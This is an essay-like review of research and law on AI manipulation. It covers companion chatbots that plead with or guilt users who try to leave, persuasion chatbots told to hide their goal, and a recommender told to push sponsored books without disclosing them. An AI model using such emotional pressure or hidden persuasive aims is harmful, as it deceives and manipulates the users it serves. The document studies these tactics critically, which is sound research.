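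Attempted fraud is still wrong when the victim sees through it, and Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish attempted from successful manipulation. The worry about policy is harder to dismiss, because a company could defend almost any tactic by saying that an attentive user would have spotted it.

### Companion chatbots and the goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said what she wants to do. They are also fairly common. They appeared in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations in three collections of earlier chatbot conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

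The researchers first tested six popular apps, sending 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the users, exchanging four pairs of messages with each companion before a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and judged which were manipulative. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave none.

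The two readers agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied their categories consistently but not that everything in those categories is manipulation. For example, one category was pressing the user to respond by asking questions, which friends often do. On three of the apps, the researchers also talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may act clingy because its users enjoy the drama.

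Next the researchers tested whether such replies keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. They then sent a ready-made goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After that, they could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for extra time but did not mention it beforehand.

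| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
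| Pleading with the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most effective was also one of the mildest: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

Some of the difference may have little to do with emotion. Unlike "Goodbye and take care," "one more thing" invites an obvious question, and the experiment had no unemotional reply that also invited one. The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, so we don't know how well these replies would delay someone who had a real reason to leave.

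De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt when the reply appeared. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they spent more time. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, and neither did guilt, even after the plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint made participants more curious than the neutral goodbye did, but it did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

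The researchers also read 250 of the first experiment's conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. About 43 per cent of these participants answered politely, and 75 per cent said again that they were leaving.

These results fit poorly with the division Carroll and colleagues propose. Many of these people could see that Jessie was trying to keep them and had not agreed to stay, which the division would count as coercion. But they could leave by clicking a button and confirming, and nobody had threatened them. They seem to have been under the same sort of mild pressure as the doctor's patient.

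In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges without taking part in it. They rated all five replies as more manipulative than a neutral one. The plea and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to stop using the app or to warn others about it. The hint, which had kept people longest, did neither, so it seemed to carry almost no penalty for the company.

### What the user cannot see

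De Freitas and colleagues describe these tactics as "hidden in plain sight" and compare them to the subliminal techniques in the EU AI Act. The comparison is weak because the user reads every word, and someone who stays because she is curious can easily say so.

But the user may not know everything that matters. The researchers supplied the "one more thing" line themselves, so Jessie probably had nothing particular to tell her. She may also not consider that longer conversations are valuable to the company, since most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. The reply reads as if a friend wanted her to stay. She also sees only her own conversation, and a plea that seems personal to her may be one of thousands that the app produces whenever anyone tries to leave.

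How much of this is hidden varies from user to user. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar tactic at Uber, whose app reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. They do not say that all such practices are manipulative, because many drivers probably understand what is going on. By the same reasoning, the same sentence from a companion app might manipulate a trusting user but not a cynical one.

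### Mistakes, carelessness and rights

Other philosophers have tried to define manipulation without relying on what the target notices. In Robert Noggle's influential 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator himself considers ideal for that person. Werner objects with the example of Egon, a narcissist who sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By Noggle's definition, Egon never manipulates anyone, however much he lies and bullies to serve those interests. The definition is also hard to apply to chatbots, because it is unclear whether they have any view about what is ideal for a user.

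Noggle's newer Mistake Account (2025), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, focuses on the target and holds that manipulation works by getting her to make a mistake. She may form a false belief, feel an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or act against her own better judgement (akrasia). Including akrasia is meant to let the account cover open pressure.

On this account, the companion chatbot's goodbye is manipulative when it works because the user makes a mistake. A user who stays because she thinks the chatbot will suffer without her is mistaken, assuming it won't suffer. A user who knows she ought to go to bed but stays to hear one more thing is also making a mistake. A user who types "take care of yourself" and then leaves has made no obvious mistake, although her message still counts toward the average. The experiments measured how long people stayed, and we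 can't tell from that alone how many of them were mistaken.

The account fits guilt trips better than the hidden-influence view does, but it is harder to apply to other kinds of pressure. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor may be making a sensible choice, given how much he depends on that doctor. If so, it is hard to say what mistake he made.

Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of careless influence. The manipulator aims to get another person to do, think or feel something, but doesn't care whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. The method may happen to reveal good reasons, but that isn't why he chose it. The target's awareness makes no difference on this definition, so Janice's father and the advertisers pursuing Zaire both count as manipulators.

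This suits AI systems well, because a system trained to prolong conversations might select whatever replies do so, whether or not the user has a reason to stay. It is less clear whether a chatbot can "aim" at anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers would say software manipulates only in a loose sense, while others would drop the requirement of intention. The carelessness could also be the designers', for example if a company rewarded its chatbot for long conversations and never checked how it achieved them.

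De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether such training, developers' instructions or something else made the companion apps behave this way. But Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave.

A drawback of Klenk's account is that it counts a great deal of influence as manipulation. He accepts that parents often manipulate small children in this sense, and he suspects that this is often permissible. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about the environment herself. He counts this as manipulation, though many people would say that an insincere politician had persuaded the voters with good reasons. If Klenk is right, two apps could send the same honest and helpful message and only one of them would be manipulating its users, depending on why its developers had chosen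 the message. Users would have no way to tell which one it was.

Sophie Gibert (2023) asks why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. A common answer is that it bypasses or damages the target's reasoning. Gibert, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, rejects this answer. She holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, and that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it first.

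Under her approach, we would look for a right that the companion's goodbye infringes, but this would not tell us whether the goodbye is manipulation. "One more thing" might infringe a right against deception if the companion has nothing more to say. The grabbed arm might infringe a right to be left alone, at least for a user who had not chosen that sort of role-play. "You're leaving already?" probably infringes no right, even if it keeps people talking for another half a minute.

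A regulator could find this useful because it would not have to decide whether a plea had bypassed anyone's reason. But Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and it has to be a right we already had grounds to believe in. A truthful plea timed for when a user is loneliest would be a hard case. It seems wrong to many people, but the only obvious right it infringes is a right not to be manipulated.

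### Hidden aims behind visible words

The best reply for the hidden-influence view is that an open message can still have a hidden aim or mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two philosophers who defend versions of this reply. Radim Belohrad claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield claims that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them.

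This fits the companion apps quite well. "Please don't leave, I need you!" reads as an expression of need. If the chatbot produces it because such replies increase the company's revenue, the user sees the plea without seeing its purpose. In the experiment, the plea kept people for about 26 seconds longer than the neutral goodbye. Users might respond differently if the app displayed that figure beside the plea.

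The reply works less well for people who are open about what they want. In Noggle's example, a child nagging for an ice cream has an obvious aim, and in Gorin's, an employee openly wants his rival to drink. Whitfield answers that a manipulator need only be able to deny his intentions plausibly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that nagging depends even on plausible deniability. Zaire understands both the aim and the mechanism of the advertisements, but they affect her anyway.

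The view can also be made too broad. People rarely know exactly why a good story or a warm smile moves them, so if an unknown mechanism were enough to make an influence hidden, much honest persuasion would be hidden too. Defenders of the view therefore have to say which facts a person must know. Carroll and colleagues list several that users of an AI system may not know, including how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it and even that it is operating at all. They find it unclear which of these, if any, are essential.

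The hidden-influence view also implies that a company could stop manipulating people by announcing its aims, even if those people behaved just as before. If an announcement changed nothing, it would be strange to say that it had turned manipulation into persuasion. Experiments on disclosure can test whether such announcements change people's behavior.

Concealment is still strong evidence of manipulation. A company with a good reason to offer its users normally wants them to see it. One that hides how it is influencing them probably expects that they would object, or that the technique would stop working, if they knew. Concealment can be innocent, as with the nurse and the app's revision timetable, but a provider that hides a technique should have to give an innocent explanation.

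Openness is much weaker evidence of persuasion than hiddenness is of manipulation, because some manipulative techniques work even when the user can see them. An AI companion that says it has one more thing to tell the user may have something worth hearing, but the user can find out only by staying.

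## What the person has to know: the system, its purpose and its technique

Suppose a woman who is moving house asks the chat assistant on an electricity company's website about tariffs. The assistant answers her question and adds that most households on her new street have chosen a two-year fixed contract. She can read every word of this, but there is a lot she may not know about it:

- An AI system wrote the message.
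- A price-comparison firm runs the assistant and earns a commission on every contract.
- The purpose of the message is to sell her the two-year contract.
- The technique relies on people's tendency to copy their neighbours.
- The assistant is using that technique now, in the sentence about her street.
- Customers who read such a sentence are more likely to sign.

She could know some of these facts without the others. She might realise she is talking to an AI and trust it more because she assumes software has nothing to gain. She might know that companies like to mention what the neighbours do, but not think of it while reading about her own street.

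The facts also help her in different ways. If she knows about the commission, she can look up other tariffs. If she recognises the technique, she can ask whether her neighbours' choice is any guide to her own bills, which it might be if they compared the tariffs carefully. If she knew the size of the effect, she would know how far to correct for it, but even the company probably knows only the average effect on its customers.

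Asking whether the user was aware is incomplete without specifying what they were aware of. In its Guidelines on manipulation, the European Commission asks whether people know about the technique and its possible effects, while the EU's rules on chatbot disclosure mostly concern whether people know that an AI is involved.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a rough measure of covertness based on how poorly people understand a system's operation. Researchers already test, for example, whether tools for explaining a model help people predict what it will do. But someone can predict a system's behaviour without knowing its purpose. After a few conversations, the woman might correctly expect the assistant to mention her neighbours whenever she hesitates, and still not know that anyone earns a commission.

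### Announcing a technique and showing each use of it

Knowing about a technique is also different from being able to notice when it is being used. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, shows why this matters with the example of a government that wants people to eat better. The government splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters, too brief for anyone to see, into a television programme popular with a group whose diet is poor. Bovens assumes for the sake of argument that the pictures would work.

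Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* popularized nudging, object to the government's use of subliminal images because it is not transparent. They would still object if the government announced that it was using the images to fight social problems, because people can't monitor images they can't see. Yet they approve of a school cafeteria that places healthier food earlier in the line so that more students take it. The school could also announce its policy, so an announcement can't be what makes the cafeteria acceptable and the subliminal images unacceptable.

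Bovens explains the difference with two kinds of transparency. *Type interference transparency* means that the influencer discloses the kind of technique it uses. *Token interference transparency* means that people can detect each token, or individual use, of that technique. For example, a student can see that the fruit comes before the cake on the counter, but a viewer can't see the carrot-eater even if the government has announced that it uses the technique.

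Bovens settles for transparency in principle, which means that a watchful person could spot the nudge, work out its intention and complain if the government had exceeded its mandate. The school doesn't have to point out every instance. Bovens worries that a billboard beside the food explaining the arrangement and its purpose would weaken the nudge, because these techniques "work best in the dark". Subliminal images fail even this standard. If voters approved them for one purpose, the government could also slip in advertisements for its own re-election. Experts with special equipment might catch it, but Bovens thinks people want to be able to check for themselves, which is especially important for the minority who never wanted the government to nudge them.

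This standard protects the public better than it protects any one student. If a few watchful people can expose an abuse, the government has a reason to avoid it. But most students in a lunch queue aren't looking for a nudge, and it works on them whether or not somebody else could have noticed it. Transparency in principle is therefore a sensible check on the influencer, but it doesn't show that a particular person was aware of the influence.

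The open version of the language app discloses only the type of cue it uses. The learner knows that the app flashes Spanish words, but she can't tell whether the last flash was *pan* or the name of a bakery that pays the company. The app could partly fix this by recording every flash and letting her replay them slowly. She still wouldn't notice the cues during the lesson, but she could check afterwards whether the company had shown her only what it promised.

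A chatbot user can see every word addressed to her but not how the message changes for other people. The woman choosing a tariff can't see that the assistant tells parents the contract is popular with families and tells pensioners it is popular with pensioners. Her conversation seems to satisfy Bovens's condition easily because all the words are visible, but she is closer to the television viewer than to the student in the cafeteria, where everyone sees the same counter.

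The ability to notice an influence is also distinct from the ability to resist it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be resistible without being transparent.

### What the disclosure rules cover

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026), systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text had until 2 December to comply. The article requires chatbot providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI.

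Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell people that they are talking to an AI. It is not enough to bury a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", announce that "services on this website use AI" or state only that the system uses a large language model. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks about its nature. In riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with an AI companion, the Commission thinks regular reminders will probably be needed.

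A provider can leave out the notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. An average member of the likely audience should have almost no doubt that AI is being used. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify for the exception, but a robot pet that looks and behaves very much like a real animal would not.

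These notices disclose that the user is talking to an AI, but not what the AI is trying to do. A companion app could show such a notice every ten minutes and still give users a reason to stay whenever they said goodbye.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, are a partial exception. The Commission says that an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The article requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI, so a provider could challenge the additional duty in court. Knowing whom an agent acts for is often more useful than knowing that it is artificial. The woman choosing an electricity contract, for example, would learn more from being told that the agent works for a comparison firm.

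Article 50 of the AI Act has separate rules for systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data. An organisation using such a system must tell people that the system is operating, but the Act does not require the organisation to explain why. A shop could post a notice that its cameras read customers' emotions and leave out what it does with the results. Data-protection law may require the shop to disclose more.

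The disclosure rules have other gaps. People must label deepfakes they make with AI and AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule on text does not cover ordinary advertising copy. Recommender systems fall outside the rule on chatbots because they do not converse with anyone, although the EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain the main factors that determine their rankings. The duty to identify a chatbot may not apply to the language app if it has no conversational tutor. If it has one, the duty would cover the tutor but not the flashes.

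*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) recommends the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, as a better model. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but it requires political advertisements to carry a notice identifying them as political and naming the sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose who would see the advertisement, recipients must also receive an explanation of the main criteria and logic behind that choice.

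| Rule | An AI is involved | Who is behind it | What it is for | Which technique it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50, chatbots | Yes | Only for AI agents, as the Commission reads it | No | No |
| Article 50, emotion recognition | Yes | No | No | Only that a system is reading emotions |
| Article 50, deepfakes and some published text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Political advertising regulation | Not in general | Yes | Only that it is a political advertisement | Only how personal data selected the audience |

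None of these rules requires an influencer to point out each use of a persuasive technique or estimate its effect. Complying with Article 50 is therefore a poor defence against a charge of manipulation. The European Commission itself says that a system can meet every duty in Article 50 and still break the ban in Article 5. Displaying "You are chatting with an AI" does not tell users what they need to know to make an informed decision, as the Commission understands the term.

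### An experiment with three levels of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested how much difference such notices make. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply, they recruited 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a proposed policy by answering three questions on scales from 0 to 100, then discussed the policy with a chatbot that argued for it. After two to six exchanges, the participant rated the policy again.

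The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade the participant with facts, research findings and expert opinion, without revealing that goal. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They used the instructions that had worked best in an earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and 60 policies from that study on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive.

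The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw an ordinary chat window. Another had to view a card for at least ten seconds, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

The third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. A highlighted box warned them that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", stated the position it would argue for and added that it had been told not to admit this. Below the box, the card quoted the relevant part of the chatbot's instructions and listed the kinds of evidence it would use. This group's banner also mentioned the instruction to change people's opinions.

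The chatbot was the same throughout. The researchers never sent it information about which group a participant was in, so it could not adjust its arguments to the disclosure.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | Average agreement with "I feel deceived", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% | 1.78 |
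| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% | 1.74 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% | 2.02 |

(The researchers counted people as openly disagreeing if they used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt" at least once. It is a crude measure, but it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves afterwards.)

The AI label made almost no difference, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed with an equivalence test. In this kind of test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would have to be to matter, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. A finding of "no significant difference" on an ordinary statistical test would not have shown that the results were nearly the same, because a study can miss a real difference if it is too small.

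Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set that limit at 3.7 points. After they adjusted for people's starting attitudes, the label changed the shift by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 2 points less persuasion to about 2 points more. The interval lies inside the limit, so by this test the label was practically equivalent to no label. The interval is also much narrower than the limit, which is arguably generous for a total effect of 12.6 points, and it rules out a reduction of more than about a sixth of that effect.

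The label probably failed because people already knew what it told them. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30 per cent of the people who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. Nearly 98 per cent of those who saw the label remembered it, so it did not fail because people missed it.

The experiment shows that disclosing a chatbot's identity does little good when people already know it. It cannot show how disclosure would affect people who took the chatbot for a human, because there were hardly any. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two other studies that help to answer that question. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written persuasive messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories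 by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. Together, the three studies suggest that knowing an argument comes from a machine has little effect on how persuasive it is.

Labels may still be worth having for other reasons. The Commission also wants them to prevent impersonation and fraud. People who use research websites are probably better at recognising a chatbot than an elderly man who receives an unexpected phone call. An AI label on a picture in a news feed may also tell people something they couldn't have guessed.

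The intent disclosure, by contrast, reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. About 79 per cent of the group remembered the disclosure, and the researchers estimate a reduction of about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

People in this group were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they reported arguing against it more in their heads. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label. This looks more like scrutiny than irritation, but the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring the change in attitude, so they can't show that one caused the other.

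### What the experiment leaves open

The intent disclosure revealed the chatbot's purpose, its method and its orders to hide the purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they can't separate the effects of these three. The orders could matter a great deal, since people might become suspicious of a campaign on learning that it had told its chatbot to hide its aims. An honest campaign would have no such orders to disclose, so it might lose less than half of its effect by being open.

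The disclosure was also unusually hard to ignore. Participants had to look at it for ten seconds and were seeing it for the first time. Someone who met the same banner on every website would probably stop reading it, as most of us have with cookie notices. On the other hand, participants had to complete two exchanges with the chatbot before they could move on. In real life, some people would read the warning and close the window, which the experiment could not measure.

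The study relied on the attitudes people reported immediately after the conversation. Some participants who had just read a prominent warning that a chatbot would try to change their minds may not have wanted to admit that it had succeeded. If so, the true reduction was smaller than 6.8 points. The results also come from one model using one style of persuasion on British adults, and the researchers chose policies on which people's views were relatively easy to shift.

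Another problem is that intent disclosure relies on companies to describe their own intentions honestly. The researchers could quote the chatbot's real instructions because they had written them. A company might publish a vague or misleading version, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Companies have little reason to disclose a chatbot's intent voluntarily. People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the AI label did, and were more in favour of penalties against organisations that use such methods. They also rated the chatbot 0.6 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. By the Commission's standard these ratings are backwards, because the people who knew the chatbot's purpose and method were best able to judge it. The chatbot was no more manipulative in their group than in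 the others, but they knew more about it. A company that relied on user ratings to find out whether its chatbot was manipulative would conclude that it should disclose less.

### Whether the method survives disclosure

A common way to look for manipulation, which we can call the disclosure test, is to ask whether the influencer could reveal the method and still have it work. This is close to Strudler's idea that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of it. The disclosure test has a practical advantage because researchers can reveal a method to some people, conceal it from others and compare the results.

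Bovens's billboard is a simple version of the test. The arrangement must have depended on students' ignorance if they stopped taking the fruit once they had read the billboard, but not if they took just as much.

In the chatbot experiment, the shift was 6.3 points in the group that saw the instructions, compared with around 12.6 points when the instructions were concealed. About half the effect survived, so it depended only partly on concealment. A yes-or-no test is of little use for interpreting this result, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the chatbot was half manipulative.

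These figures are averages, so they don't show how the effect varied between people. Perhaps nearly everyone moved half as far as they would have without the warning. Or perhaps half the people ignored the warning and moved just as far, while the other half refused to move at all. The method would have failed the test completely for those who refused.

The lost half of the effect may also not have been entirely due to manipulation, because people who learn that someone wants to change their minds may become too suspicious. A doctor who begins by saying she intends to talk a patient into a vaccine may make him so wary that he dismisses evidence that should have convinced him.

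The chatbot's evidence was mostly accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated procedure to check 12,681 factual claims from the conversations, and 95.7 per cent scored above 50 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 100. That threshold is lenient, but 70 per cent of the claims scored at least 90. Falsehoods therefore can't explain most of the persuasion in any of the groups.

To judge whether disclosure improved people's judgment or only made them more cautious, we would need to know how far the evidence should have moved them. If a sensible person would have moved by six points, then the people who didn't know the chatbot's purpose moved about twice as far as they should have, and disclosure corrected the error. But if a sensible person would have moved by twelve points, disclosure led people to move only half as far as they should have. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer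 to the truth, and it is hard to see how anyone could work out the right number for 60 disputed policies.

There is some reason to think at least part of the correction was justified. A chatbot with orders to promote a policy will choose the facts that favour it. These may all be true, but someone who knows about the orders can infer that there are probably good facts on the other side that she hasn't heard. The chatbot's purpose is relevant evidence about the policy, so it makes sense for her to be less impressed. The people who saw no disclosure knew that a campaign was behind the conversation and could have made some of this allowance themselves, though they could not have known that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal.

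How people use a disclosure is therefore more informative than how much the effect shrinks. In a well-known example that Bovens discusses, people buying a new car readily add an expensive radio, but they would never buy the same radio at the same price if the dealer offered it the next day. When somebody points this out, they usually try to be more consistent. Some decide against the radio, while others decide that they wanted it all along and would pay for it the next day too. Both groups have reconsidered the purchase with a fact they lacked before, even though the disclosure changed only some of their decisions.

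The half of the chatbot's effect that survived disclosure was probably persuasion for the most part, because the chatbot worked by giving people information and they knew what it was for. But surviving the disclosure test doesn't make an effect persuasion, because some pressure works even when people know about it. Janice's father could tell her beforehand that he was going to guilt-trip her, and she might still cancel her holiday.

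The test's result also depends on exactly what the influencer discloses. The intent disclosure in the experiment described a type of influence. People learned in advance what the chatbot would try to do, and the banner kept reminding them, but nothing marked the individual sentences that the chatbot had chosen for their persuasive effect. Marking each of those sentences might have reduced the shift further, or might only have annoyed people.

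If the language app's learner still picks up words from the flashes in the open version, the technique works even when its type is disclosed, so it cannot have depended on her ignorance of the method. But disclosing each instance by making every flash noticeable would change the technique, because a picture of a loaf with the word *pan* clearly visible on it is an ordinary flashcard.

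## When knowing about the influence is not enough to resist it

Telling people about an influence helps them only if they can do something about it, so it matters that Recital 29 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, includes techniques that people know about but "are not able to control or resist". The recital says that virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces could make such techniques easier to use, because they give a system more control over what reaches a person's senses.

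Paragraph 68 of the Guidelines applies the same idea to purposefully manipulative techniques, which may push people into decisions they would not normally make, even if they are aware of the attempt. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that uses background sounds or images to make its users more anxious. A user might still become more anxious even after noticing the sound and understanding its purpose.

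Resistibility is therefore a separate condition from awareness, because a person can know about an influence and still be unable to stop it from working on her. In one optical illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Measuring the lines doesn't make them look equal, but someone who has measured them can still cut two planks to the same length. Similarly, the anxious user may be unable to calm down but able to put off a purchase until the sound has stopped. The Act is concerned with people's decisions and behaviour, so the legal question is whether she can avoid acting on the anxiety.

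Courts would have to decide how difficult resistance must be. A literal reading of "not able" would cover very little, because people can nearly always close a chat window. Elsewhere the Guidelines require a substantial reduction in a person's ability to decide for herself, which suggests that "not able" could include cases where resistance is possible but unusually hard. The wording of Article 5 is also a problem, because it refers to the ability to make an *informed* decision, and someone who knows all about a technique but gives in anyway is well informed. The recital is the best argument for reading the article to include the ability to act on that information, but it can only help to interpret the article.

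When a person goes along with an influence she knows about, an outside observer cannot tell whether she is unable to resist it or does not want to.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro encountered this problem in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. Of the books each person saw, the researchers randomly designated a fifth as sponsored.

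Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest asked a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time and found five books for each request, one of them sponsored. The researchers tested four versions of it:

- The neutral version put the sponsored book first but showed the catalogue's own descriptions.
- The persuasive version wrote its own descriptions. Its instructions were to make the sponsored book much more attractive than the others and never to mention the sponsorship.
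- The labelled version also tried to persuade, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label marked each of them.
- The subtle version had to persuade without arousing suspicion, for example by giving all five books descriptions of similar length.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

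| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The neutral chatbot did not lead significantly more people to sponsored books than the search page did, but instructing the chatbot to persuade greatly increased the number.

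The subtle chatbot was the hardest of the persuasive chatbots to detect, but also the weakest. It influenced fewer people than the labelled version, which disclosed its interest. To avoid suspicion, it had to make less use of the tactics that worked, such as tying the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. How well a system hides its influence is therefore a poor guide to how strong that influence is.

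### Failing to notice, failing to resist or agreeing

In the labelled group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book despite the warning. Some would have done so anyway but, judging by the neutral chatbot's results, persuasion accounts for about 29 of those percentage points. The readers who make up those 29 points may have overlooked the persuasion, been unable to resist it, or liked the recommendation.

When asked about bias, only 39.9 per cent of the labelled group said they had noticed any. Many of the others may have overlooked the labels, or they may have seen them but not thought of an openly sponsored recommendation as biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not take them into account when they judged the chatbot's descriptions.

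The labels also revealed only part of what the chatbot was doing. It praised the sponsored book and either added caveats to the other four or gave them perfunctory descriptions. Playing down the alternatives in these ways predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did, although this is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label may discount the praise for that book, but she can't learn from the label that the chatbot has deliberately made the others sound dull. Occasionally the labelled chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

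The recommendations are hard to defend as good advice because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm told the reader nothing about which of the five would suit her best. But following the recommendations may not have harmed her. All five books were the catalogue's closest matches to her request, and people in every group were about equally confident that their choice was a good fit. Someone who would be happy with any of five novels has little reason to resist a push towards one of them, though she might be more careful if the chatbot were recommending a pension.

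The experiment does not show that people were unable to resist. In the labelled group, 44.5 per cent chose an unsponsored book, which took no more effort than choosing a sponsored one. To show that people could not resist, the researchers would have had to find participants who wanted to avoid sponsored books but chose them anyway, and they did not ask whether participants wanted to avoid them.

They did give people a chance to change their minds. After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the persuasive chatbot's group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now gave it up, or about one in six. So did 23 of about 155 in the labelled group, but only 10 of about 133 who had used the search page. (A few people in each group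 switched from the dollar to the book. All these counts include people who had chosen unsponsored books.)

If people had already learned what they needed to know from the labels, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group. Perhaps many readers ignored the labels. Or the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, may have given them new information or just annoyed them.

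Most people who had kept their books still kept them after the debriefing, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of genuine conviction. This is fairly weak evidence. More than 60 per cent of the people who had used a persuasive chatbot had already preferred a dollar to their book, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. The others could exchange their book only for a dollar, not for one of the books the chatbot had disparaged.

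### What a non-significant result leaves open

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference of 5.7 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The labels may still have had an effect. After correction for multiple comparisons, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8. The persuasive chatbot had added 34.4 points to the neutral chatbot's figure, so the labels could have removed more than two-fifths of that effect, or none of it. The researchers had planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of around ten points but not a smaller one. They tested the two versions a few weeks apart, in January and February 2026, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

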